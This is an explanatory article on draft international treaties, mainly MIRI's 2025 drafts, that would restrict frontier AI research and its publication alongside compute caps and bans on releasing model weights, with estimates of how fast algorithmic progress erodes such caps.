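# Restricting the publication of frontier AI research alongside bans on releasing model weights

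## What is there to restrict besides model weights?

Restrictions on AI research limit who may do, or publish, work that makes powerful AI systems cheaper to build or more capable. Most proposals for controlling frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, deal with chips or with the release of model weights, the numbers a trained model consists of. A few draft treaties also cover research. One, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, would have the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence by limiting large training runs and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, the research that lowers the computing power a dangerous model needs. MIRI cites as a precedent the "born secret" rule of the US Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from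 the moment anyone creates it.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

Building a frontier model takes computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper from the MIRI team behind the draft, names these three as the primary drivers of AI progress, and this division is standard in the field.

Training starts from a network with random weights. The developer's computers feed it text, the network predicts the next word fragment (a "token"), and a standard procedure adjusts every weight slightly to improve that prediction. After trillions of tokens, the network can write, translate and program. A shorter phase, post-training, then shapes its behaviour with worked examples and rewards for good answers.

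Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a simple language model, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that about thirty models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

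An algorithmic insight is a piece of know-how, such as an architecture, a training method or a recipe for mixing data. Some insights directly reduce the training compute given by the rule of thumb. A "mixture-of-experts" network, for example, divides most of its weights into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 284 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion for any one token, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026). By the rule of thumb, training it takes about a twentieth of the compute that a plain network of the same size would need. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, since a plain network with 284 billion weights would probably be the better model, but the saving is still large and requires no new chip.

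Developers prepare training data by filtering web text and removing duplicates, writing synthetic examples, and building practice environments in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. Scher lists high-quality environments, along with algorithms, as things a halt agreement might try to keep from spreading.

What comes out at the end is a file of weights.

### Handing over a model, handing over a method

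A developer who releases weights gives away a finished product. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses "open-weight" for any release whose trained parameters people can download or run locally, whether or not the training data or code is available. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only enough hardware to run the model. In tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single server with four AMD accelerators produced about 1,300 tokens a second while handling 64 requests at once. Larger models need more hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, about ten times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. People who have the weights can also change the model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for instance, covers further training of all the weights in the DeepSeek-V4 family on Huawei's Ascend chips.

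Publishing a method hands over no model at all. Take the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers described in 2017. The language networks before it mostly read text one word after another, which made it hard to spread the work over many processors. A transformer instead computes three lists of numbers for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and the strength of each match sets how much of that token's value flows into the result. In symbols:

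$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here softmax turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and *d* is the length of a key. A computer can calculate this for every position in a text at once.

A competent programmer could write the paper's design out in a few pages of code and train it on whatever text and chips they had, but a reader with neither data nor chips got only the idea. At first, training took little hardware. Google's team trained the larger of its original models in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. OpenAI, which had more ambitious plans and the money for them, built its GPT series on the design, as Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts.

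Publishing a method can have wider effects than releasing weights. Someone who holds a model's weights can extend its abilities only so far beyond what training gave it, but a method can be used in every model trained afterwards, including models much stronger than the one its inventors had in mind. Methods are also harder to guard. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, and a security team can at least watch for a transfer of that size. Algorithmic secrets, Scher writes, are often "small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure", and an employee can simply memorize one. Another laboratory can also discover the same method independently, but it would not arrive at the same weights by chance.

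A ban on releasing weights would incidentally limit the disclosure of some methods. Running a downloaded model requires knowing its architecture, so every open-weight release discloses it. The training recipe stays undisclosed unless the developer also publishes it.

Model weights and published training methods are more useful together than separately. DeepSeek released both in January 2025 with R1, which it trained to reason step by step, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the compute cost of the reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000, compared with an estimated $5.576 million for the base model. The larger figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Anyone who downloads the base model can apply the published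 method without paying to train the base model.

### What developers publish now

Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their models. DeepSeek published a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a family of downloadable models, the strongest of which matched the best closed models on many reasoning tests in the company's own comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of weights, the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their largest models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The index also uses a list of notable models maintained by the research group Epoch AI, which includes 95 from 2025. Developers offered 45 of these through an API, a connection that lets customers use a model without having a copy of it. They released 80 of the 95 without training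 code and only four with open-source training code.

The models that stay closed are generally the stronger ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a set of open models, reports a test in which OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra caught 77.4% of known errors in research papers, while the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, caught 51.5%. The gap varies from test to test.

Disclosure has been shrinking on several measures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies against 100 criteria, and the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop came from changes to the index, which rewrote many criteria and added new companies, some of which scored badly. But companies also disclosed less on specific items. AI21 Labs stated the compute it had used in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and, according to Stanford's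 announcement of the index (2025), had published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship open-weight model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late enough to draw questions from British lawmakers.

Developers who release a model's weights do not always disclose how they trained it, either. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models fell into two groups: IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the far more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation for 41 releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from text. The 27 releases that offered little beyond weights met 5.19 criteria on average. The 14 that came with training code and substantial information about the data met 16.07, though the grouping partly guarantees that result. In 24 comparisons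 between successive releases from the same developer, the later release met fewer criteria in 11 and more in six. DeepSeek met 6 criteria in three consecutive releases, then 5, 4 and 3 in the next three. The Llama 1 report named its data sources and their proportions, and no later Llama report has matched it.

Islam and Zaman's criteria for these scores cover data, compute, training code, and the stages and objectives of training, but not the network's architecture. A developer can therefore score poorly and still publish the efficiency technique that a competitor would most like to have. Such algorithmic insights matter most for a treaty on research.

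Companies still write papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 1,425 papers on large general-purpose models from 163 industry institutions, and Google and Microsoft each produced more than any university. But companies have changed which papers they publish. For a decade, technology firms had recruited academics by promising they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that by February 2024 leading AI firms were asking staff to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

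Google DeepMind has the best-documented rules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the story, adds that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher told the newspaper: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers were never published, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. All of this rests on one newspaper's sources, so the rules may be looser or tighter in practice. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026)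 described growing frustration among DeepMind's London employees over legally binding limits on what they may say.

### Three reasons for withholding research

The DeepMind embargo has an obvious commercial purpose. It lets Google use a method for six months before competitors can read about it, which is a long lead in the AI industry. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A commercial motive also explains why a company would suppress an unflattering comparison, even though no one could use it to build anything.

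Governments may want secrecy for national advantage, so that domestic laboratories have a method and foreign ones do not. US export controls on AI chips apply the same reasoning to hardware. The natural tool for restricting ideas is classification, which legally limits information to people the state has cleared. Cleared researchers continue the work, possibly faster than before.

From the standpoint of preventing a catastrophe, a sufficiently dangerous method is dangerous in anyone's hands, including its inventor's. On this view, keeping the method from rivals while using it in-house achieves little. The restriction has to apply to domestic and foreign laboratories alike, which is why it appears in treaties, and it may have to stop the research as well as its publication.

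The motives for restricting research can be hard to separate, as a recent case shows. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They said that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and they had also consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), published after a week in which conflicting warnings had rattled markets, reported that the companies and the government then coordinated on calming the public. Protecting everyone's encryption and telling Washington first are compatible aims, and outsiders cannot tell how much each aim mattered. Some of the limits also apply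 to work inside the companies. Both are adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

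If a government delayed every paper about cheaper training by six months, a company worried about competitors would welcome the rule, provided it could still use its own research internally. A security official would ask for exemptions so that allied laboratories could share results early. MIRI's team would consider the delay nearly useless, since every laboratory could keep training better models in the meantime. The motive for restricting research would also determine how to treat a paper showing that a popular training method makes models deceptive. Its author's employer might prefer to bury it, while anyone worried about catastrophe would want it published at once.

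Commercial secrecy already prevents the publication of some research that a treaty would restrict. Scher reasons that as long as the leading laboratories neither publish nor leak their methods, outsiders can learn only what the open-source community knows, which is "perhaps several months behind the frontier". But the laboratories chose secrecy and can abandon it whenever publishing benefits them more, and it doesn't limit what they build for themselves.

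## What would the draft treaties forbid?

A halt agreement would replace the laboratories' voluntary secrecy with legal duties. MIRI has produced two drafts. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), revised the first in November 2025. Both are sketches that leave many details to unwritten annexes, and MIRI calls the first a starting point by people who "aren't policy experts".

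Both drafts ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10^24 that the drafters give for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released at the end of 2024. They also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. This cap is lower because some weights are already public. By the drafters' count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many were free to download. The drafters think that nobody can stop people from running those models but that states can stop large modifications. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to an international body. Anyone could do smaller runs without oversight.

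### Restricted research in the two versions

Article VIII of each draft sets the limits on research.

| Subject | Book draft | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Anything in the categories below | Only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capabilities or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements for general-purpose systems that significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required |
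| Training on scattered or ordinary machines | All distributed or decentralized methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the compute limits |
| Approaches other than machine learning | All research | Research that meets the general test |
| AI chips | Better ways of making them, and faster or more efficient designs | The same |
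| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt, unless the work advances general abilities |

The book draft sets no minimum size for an improvement. It would restrict research on a trick that saves one per cent of training compute, or on a better way of cleaning web text, because its definition of frontier methods includes architectures, data curation, data generation and training algorithms. The definition leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. The draft's category for approaches other than machine learning is broader still. The drafters concede that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and might need refining to exclude spellcheckers. Read literally, that definition and the category for other approaches would together cover a paper on a route planner that follows hand-written rules.

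The report's restrictions apply only to research that matters to superintelligence. Both drafts define superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one knows how far current systems are from that, so it is hard to tell whether a given paper "materially" shortens the distance. Scher and colleagues keep the option of restricting brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and rule-based AI if any of them starts to look like a route to superintelligence. They left the chip categories alone, partly because more efficient chips use less electricity and so make a data centre easier to hide.

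The notes changed less than the treaty text. They still describe a prohibition on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", while Article VIII restricts only research that yields dramatic savings. This matters because small savings compound, and the article has no rule for adding them up. Seven papers that each cut compute by a tenth would together cut it by more than half, though hardly anyone would call any one of them dramatic.

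The report also introduces a whitelist of approved AI techniques, kept by the international body. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on the list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check the code against it, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The book draft was less strict. A developer had to report such a run and give the agency access to its data, and the run counted as approved if the agency neither answered nor asked for more time within thirty days.

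The whitelist restricts training but not publication, so a researcher could legally publish a technique that no one was yet allowed to use in a sizeable run. For those runs, the whitelist is much stricter than Article VIII because it forbids every technique the international body hasn't yet approved, including harmless ones.

### When publication becomes illegal

An international Research Controls division would sort restricted research into "controlled" research, which states may allow but must monitor and open to the division's review, and "banned" research ("prohibited" in the report), which states must neither conduct nor allow. Neither draft gives a criterion for the sorting.

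The limit on publication applies only to banned research. Paragraph 3 of MIRI's *Article VIII* in the book draft (paragraph 4 in the report) bars states from assisting, encouraging or sharing such research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, "teaching" or "publishing" it. Researchers can therefore publish controlled research. States must make it available to the division, but no rule covers whether the division sees it before the public does. If it did, controlled research would go through a form of pre-publication review.

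This clause binds states, so a government would have to pass its own law to restrict a professor's lecture or journal article. The drafters explain that they wrote the clause to close gaps between countries, as when a company in one country hires someone in another to operate chips in a third.

It is also unclear how the clause would treat old knowledge. A textbook account of the transformer contains no new improvement, so it would probably be allowed. But the book draft restricts distributed training methods whether they are new or decades old. If the division banned that whole category, a university lecture on splitting a training run across machines would count as teaching banned research.

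Article XIII of the report would also limit publication. It would allow the international body to test new models to keep its thresholds up to date. The details of those tests would be secret by default, according to MIRI's summary. The body's Director-General could release them only if they judged that this would reduce the chance of human extinction.

### Who moves the lines

The Research Controls division would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions about them and revise them as the field changes. Each member state would send a representative. An Executive Council would have to approve lasting changes. In the book draft, the council has the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and it decides by majority. In the report, it starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto.

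Under either draft, the Director-General could immediately change what counts as restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Either Washington or Beijing could use its veto to let an emergency restriction expire, or to keep a ban in place after most scientists had come to think it pointless. Researchers in France or India would work within limits that only two foreign governments could decide. The report allows the council to grow and to invite other states to join its discussions without a vote. Article VIII is missing, probably by mistake, from the list of articles for which the international body may propose new technical definitions, although Article VIII refers to that procedure for changing its categories.

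### Duties at home

Under MIRI's *Article IX*, each state would create or empower an agency to apply the rules domestically. The agency would keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones so they know the limits. It would impose penalties strong enough to deter violations, and the state would pass new laws where needed. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries to the Research Controls division. For example, someone who sped up a protein model and then noticed that the method worked equally well on chatbots would report it there. Article IX doesn't promise that people who come forward will escape punishment.

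The drafters softened their notes on penalties between versions. In the book draft, they suggested modeling penalties on the US Atomic Energy Act, under which sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent could be punishable by death. They added in a footnote that states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. In the report's notes, they still say that penalties may need to be severe, but they cite the Act's fines and imprisonment and acknowledge that the precedent may not apply directly.

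Scher and colleagues propose that governments begin by restricting publication and funding. They argue that because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, making dangerous work professionally unacceptable would help on its own. They think existing US law offers usable powers. For example, export rules treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, and the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

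The proposals also call for paying AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the agreement. They might need something like the centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. MIRI describes a staged path in which the United States and China would first track AI research within their own borders and only later negotiate limits on it.

### Four imaginary papers

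Research on a training method that produces the same language model with half the compute would plainly be restricted under the book draft. Under the report, its status would depend on whether a halving is "dramatic". Scher and colleagues put ordinary progress at a threefold fall in required compute each year, so a halving equals seven or eight months of progress. They also cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute 7.2-fold, which makes a halving look modest.

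On the other hand, the method would double what a laboratory could achieve under the 10^24 cap, and two such methods would allow it to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 within the cap. The division would also have to guess whether a method tested on small models would work on large ones, since the article depends on what an improvement "would" do. A cautious division would probably ban the method, but the text doesn't require it to.

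A paper on training a single model across many small, scattered groups of computers would fall into a category that the book draft names explicitly. The report would restrict the paper if it would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored facilities. Both drafts leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and the drafters estimate that such a group would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten groups working together with no loss of efficiency would need about ten weeks. Linking them would already break the chip rules, which treat machines networked for a shared job as one cluster, but the paper would show people how to do it. The division seems very unlikely to clear it.

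The same family of techniques includes federated learning, in which phones jointly improve, for example, a keyboard's word predictions without uploading anyone's messages. A paper on federated learning would probably be unrestricted under the report, but it would be restricted research under the book draft.

Both drafts would allow research on a tumour-detection model trained by standard methods. The report exempts medical diagnosis. The book draft has no exemption, but such a model doesn't improve any frontier method. The case is harder if the team had too few labelled scans and invented a way to learn from less data that also works on language models. The report's exemption covers only work that doesn't advance general abilities, so the division would have to read the methods section closely. The team itself might not know that its method works on language models.

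If training the detector took more than 10^22 FLOP, the trick would also have to be on the whitelist, unless the international body granted an exception. Both drafts allow exceptions for medical technology. The book's draft requires a two-thirds vote of the council to grant one, while the report's draft lets the international body grant one unless the United States or China objects.

The last paper presents an interpretability technique, a way of reading a model's internal states, perhaps to find out whether the model is concealing something. Neither version of Article VIII mentions interpretability, and both appear to allow the paper because the technique doesn't train a model or change its weights. The drafters seem to have wanted this, because the book draft lets states contribute money for research on interpretability and on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers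 intend.

The report's funding clause leaves that out, and its exemption for specific applications doesn't cover a paper about general-purpose models. If the technique also showed developers which training examples had taught the model most, it would make training more efficient, and the division would have to decide whether the gain was large enough to justify a restriction. Article VIII has no provision for weighing a paper's value for safety against the capabilities it adds.

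### A committee decides

Even when a paper is clearly restricted research, the division decides whether to control or ban it, and so whether anyone may publish it. In an online discussion of the report, one reader described Article VIII as a committee that decides what counts as research toward human-level AI and bans it. The reader welcomed a serious attempt to ban such research and had no better scheme. But the reader thought the committee would face heavy pressure to loosen the rules and could easily draw a boundary that seemed sensible and was wrong. A co-author replied that the team did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and might well work on them next.

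The reader also suggested some more mechanical tests, offering them as bad ideas that might prompt better ones. One would require researchers to declare a specific task, such as driving a car, and rule out broad ones like predicting text. Another would ban any system that other people can copy into a new field with good results. This copying test does quite well on the tumour paper, since it would allow an ordinary detector and forbid the data-saving trick. But it would also cover the transformer, which works on text, images and proteins, and perhaps much of the applied research built on it. A declared task would be easier to check, but it is little guide to whether the method is useful elsewhere.

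Some discretion looks unavoidable. The drafters argue that a treaty that covered only machine learning would encourage researchers to develop something just outside the definition, and that the categories will need updating as the technology changes. They compare the division to the US agency that decides day to day what counts as a nuclear secret.

That argument justifies having a division with the power to revise the rules, but not leaving out the criterion for a ban, which matters most to an author. Researchers may ask the division where a boundary lies, but Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and gives them no right of appeal. A deadline would be easy to add, since the book draft already had one for training runs.

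### A plan that leaves research alone

An earlier draft treaty includes none of this. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states ban the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "moratorium threshold". The threshold would start at 10^24 FLOP, the same figure the MIRI team chose two years later. Because the ban covers transfer and possession, it would also prohibit releasing the weights of a model above the threshold.

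The treaty's first article defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that cuts the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that improves its capabilities. This is close to the book draft's main category, but the treaty never uses the term again. No article limits research, teaching or publication, though states may add stricter rules of their own. The provisions on information would increase disclosure by requiring civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous AI development and any insights about dangerous capabilities.

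Miotti's draft treaty would account for better algorithms by adjusting its cap on compute. States would meet at least once a year to review the cap, because dangerous systems are expected to need less and less compute. Miotti attributes this partly to new prompting techniques, which MIRI's definition of frontier methods leaves out.

A cap on training compute is simpler to run than a research ban, because officials have to agree on a number rather than on what "dramatically" means. Scientists can keep publishing, but the burden shifts to people who train models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop in a little over six years to 10^21 to keep the same models out of reach, and sixteen H100s can do that much computation in less than a day.

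## Why would a ban on releasing weights need limits on research?

A compute cap that has to fall a thousandfold in six years soon covers home computers. Mainly for this reason, Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to restrict research along with weights and chips, although they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

A ban on releasing weights stops people from copying a finished model but not from training a similar one, so it protects a model only as long as training a substitute is expensive. That cost can fall quickly. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private, and training the model took at least $4.6 million worth of cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

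A cap on training compute stops others from building an equivalent of a model whose weights are secret, but only until better algorithms bring the compute needed below the cap. After that, anyone with enough permitted chips can build one, and keeping the original weights secret no longer matters much. Cheaper chips don't weaken the cap, because they lower the price of computation without changing how much a model needs.

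### Steady progress, jumps and new paradigms

The first of three dangers Scher and colleagues describe is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability normally falls threefold each year. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable in any case.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer's 7.2-fold saving equals about 1.8 years of progress at a threefold annual rate. If progress were steady, governments could at least see their cap becoming less effective, but a jump might come without warning. Scher and colleagues worry especially about methods that make better use of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or of the computation a model does while answering. Such methods could strengthen models whose weights are already public, with no large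 training run for inspectors to notice. The cheap reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek's R1 is a mild precedent.

The third danger is an approach to AI other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The drafters expect that it would need far less compute, so a compute cap designed for neural networks would miss it. Their evidence is thin. They point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that more efficient learning is possible but doesn't show that any researcher is close to achieving it.

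### How long a cap would last

Suppose a capability needs *M* times as much compute as the cap allows, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year. The capability comes within the cap after

$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}$$

years. For a capability that needs 100 times the permitted amount, threefold progress gives 4.2 years and sixfold progress gives 2.6.

A hundredfold gap is realistic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. That figure is 100 times the cap in the MIRI drafts. If nothing slowed algorithmic progress, developers could train similar models within the cap after at most about four years, on the slower estimate of threefold progress per year. It would take up to 8.4 years at that rate, or up to 5.1 at sixfold, before they could train such models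 with less than 10^22 FLOP, where the drafts require no oversight.

The threefold rate is the older estimate. It comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. A newer estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, and then described each model's position on the scale as

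$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among models that set a new record for capability, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

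The estimates range from no progress to a fiftyfold fall each year, mostly because *k* is uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold progress, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and his co-authors distrusted the twentyfold figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked instead at the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

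| Yearly fall in required compute | Years to close a 100-fold gap | Years if one 7.2-fold jump also occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (2024 estimate) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6× (central estimate, 2025) | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 9× (best algorithms, 2025) | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 50× (top of the 2025 range) | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The rate is probably between threefold and sixfold a year, so a hundredfold margin would last only a few years. The halt might have to last for decades, according to the agreement's drafters.

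Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, while the strongest models have been gaining 0.55. By this measure, a fixed cap on the size of training runs, with no limits on research, would still allow capabilities to improve at more than half the recent pace.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, although he still thought compute might be the most important resource for AI research. He also said that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Claude models took. If they overestimated it by more for recent models than for older ones, they will also have underestimated algorithmic progress.

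### Published ideas and secret ones

A publication ban can slow progress only to the extent that progress depends on published ideas, so a reason to restrict research isn't automatically a reason to restrict publication.

Most of the gain in AI efficiency up to 2023 came from published research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that a 2024 study had found. They trained small language models with and without well-known techniques, measured the savings, and extrapolated to larger models. Published techniques explained a 3,360-fold gain. Replacing older networks, called LSTMs, with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training text contributed another factor of 3.7. Both advances appeared in open papers. The remaining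 factor of about 6.5 is unexplained and could come from secret know-how, better data or an error in the original estimate.

Since then the best methods have increasingly stayed inside companies, and Pilz and colleagues expected them to spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can't tell how much of this evidence concerned training methods, but Anthropic evidently thinks it has know-how that its competitors lack.

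Developers of open models still publish useful methods. The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists several from one open model, including Muon, a procedure for updating a network's weights that roughly halves the training compute needed. The post replies to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author thinks the usual estimates of training efficiency are misleading. That author accepts that running a model of a given ability gets about three times cheaper each year, but attributes most of this to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If so, a halt on new frontier models would end much of that trend even without limits on research, because there would be no better models to distill. Distillation can't explain the sixfold estimate for training, though, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled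 models.

A publication ban today would do little to slow Anthropic or OpenAI, which already keep their best methods to themselves. It would mostly affect the companies and universities that learn from open papers, and they have plenty of hardware to use those papers on. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google's and Meta's AI laboratories used roughly another 15%, so over half was probably elsewhere. Cutting this larger group off from new papers would help keep a model's capabilities from spreading after its developer has withheld the weights. If the aim is a halt, though, the laboratories' unpublished research matters more, and only a ban on doing the research would stop it.

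### Would progress survive a ban on large runs?

A compute cap might slow research by itself. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the gains depend on the scale of training. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They estimate that its advantage was 77-fold at the amounts of compute common in 2017 and 352-fold at those common in 2023. At small scales, all the techniques they considered together reduce the compute needed by less than a hundredfold, compared with the headline figure of 22,000-fold. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that saved more compute as training runs grew.

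This would support a cap without a research ban if the cap were small, but the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP allows runs about three times the size of GPT-3's. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Developers working under the cap would keep most of the known benefit of transformers, but they would lose the chance to discover methods that help only in larger runs.

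In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers the related question of whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could keep doing so on a fixed stock of chips. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had tested the new methods at the first year's scale, the gain might have been only 2.5-fold. On these numbers, correcting for the growth in compute would make a hundredfold margin last five years instead of 3.8. Davidson guesses that companies actually compare models only months apart, so growth in compute inflates their figures only slightly. A small correction would be bad news for treaty negotiators, but Davidson is considering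 compute that stops growing. A treaty would cut the largest runs by a factor of 100 or so, which could well have a greater effect.

Researchers might also adapt to a compute cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have produced algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. Under a lasting cap, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The cap would then draw researchers into work that makes it less effective. This seems to be the strongest reason for adding a research ban to a compute cap, but it is also the hardest to test in advance because the industry has never faced such a limit.

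A rough calculation shows how the two restrictions might combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour (*L*) and the compute available for experiments (*E*):

$$\text{speed} \propto L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

Suppose required compute falls threefold a year before any restriction. If governments cut experimental compute tenfold, progress slows to about 35% of its old speed, and a hundredfold margin lasts 12 years instead of 4.2. The margin lasts 15 years if they cut labour tenfold instead, and 42 years if they cut both compute and labour tenfold. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. A tenfold cut in labour is at the mild end of that range.

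These figures are weak evidence. Tadepalli applies the formula to a single growing company, and nobody knows whether it holds for an entire field after a tenfold cut. A cap on the size of each run also doesn't limit total experimental compute, so a laboratory could use its chips for thousands of small experiments unless inspectors prevented it. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so those experiments would be less informative than the ones laboratories run now. AI systems also already do some of the research labour, which makes it harder to reduce by threatening people with prison.

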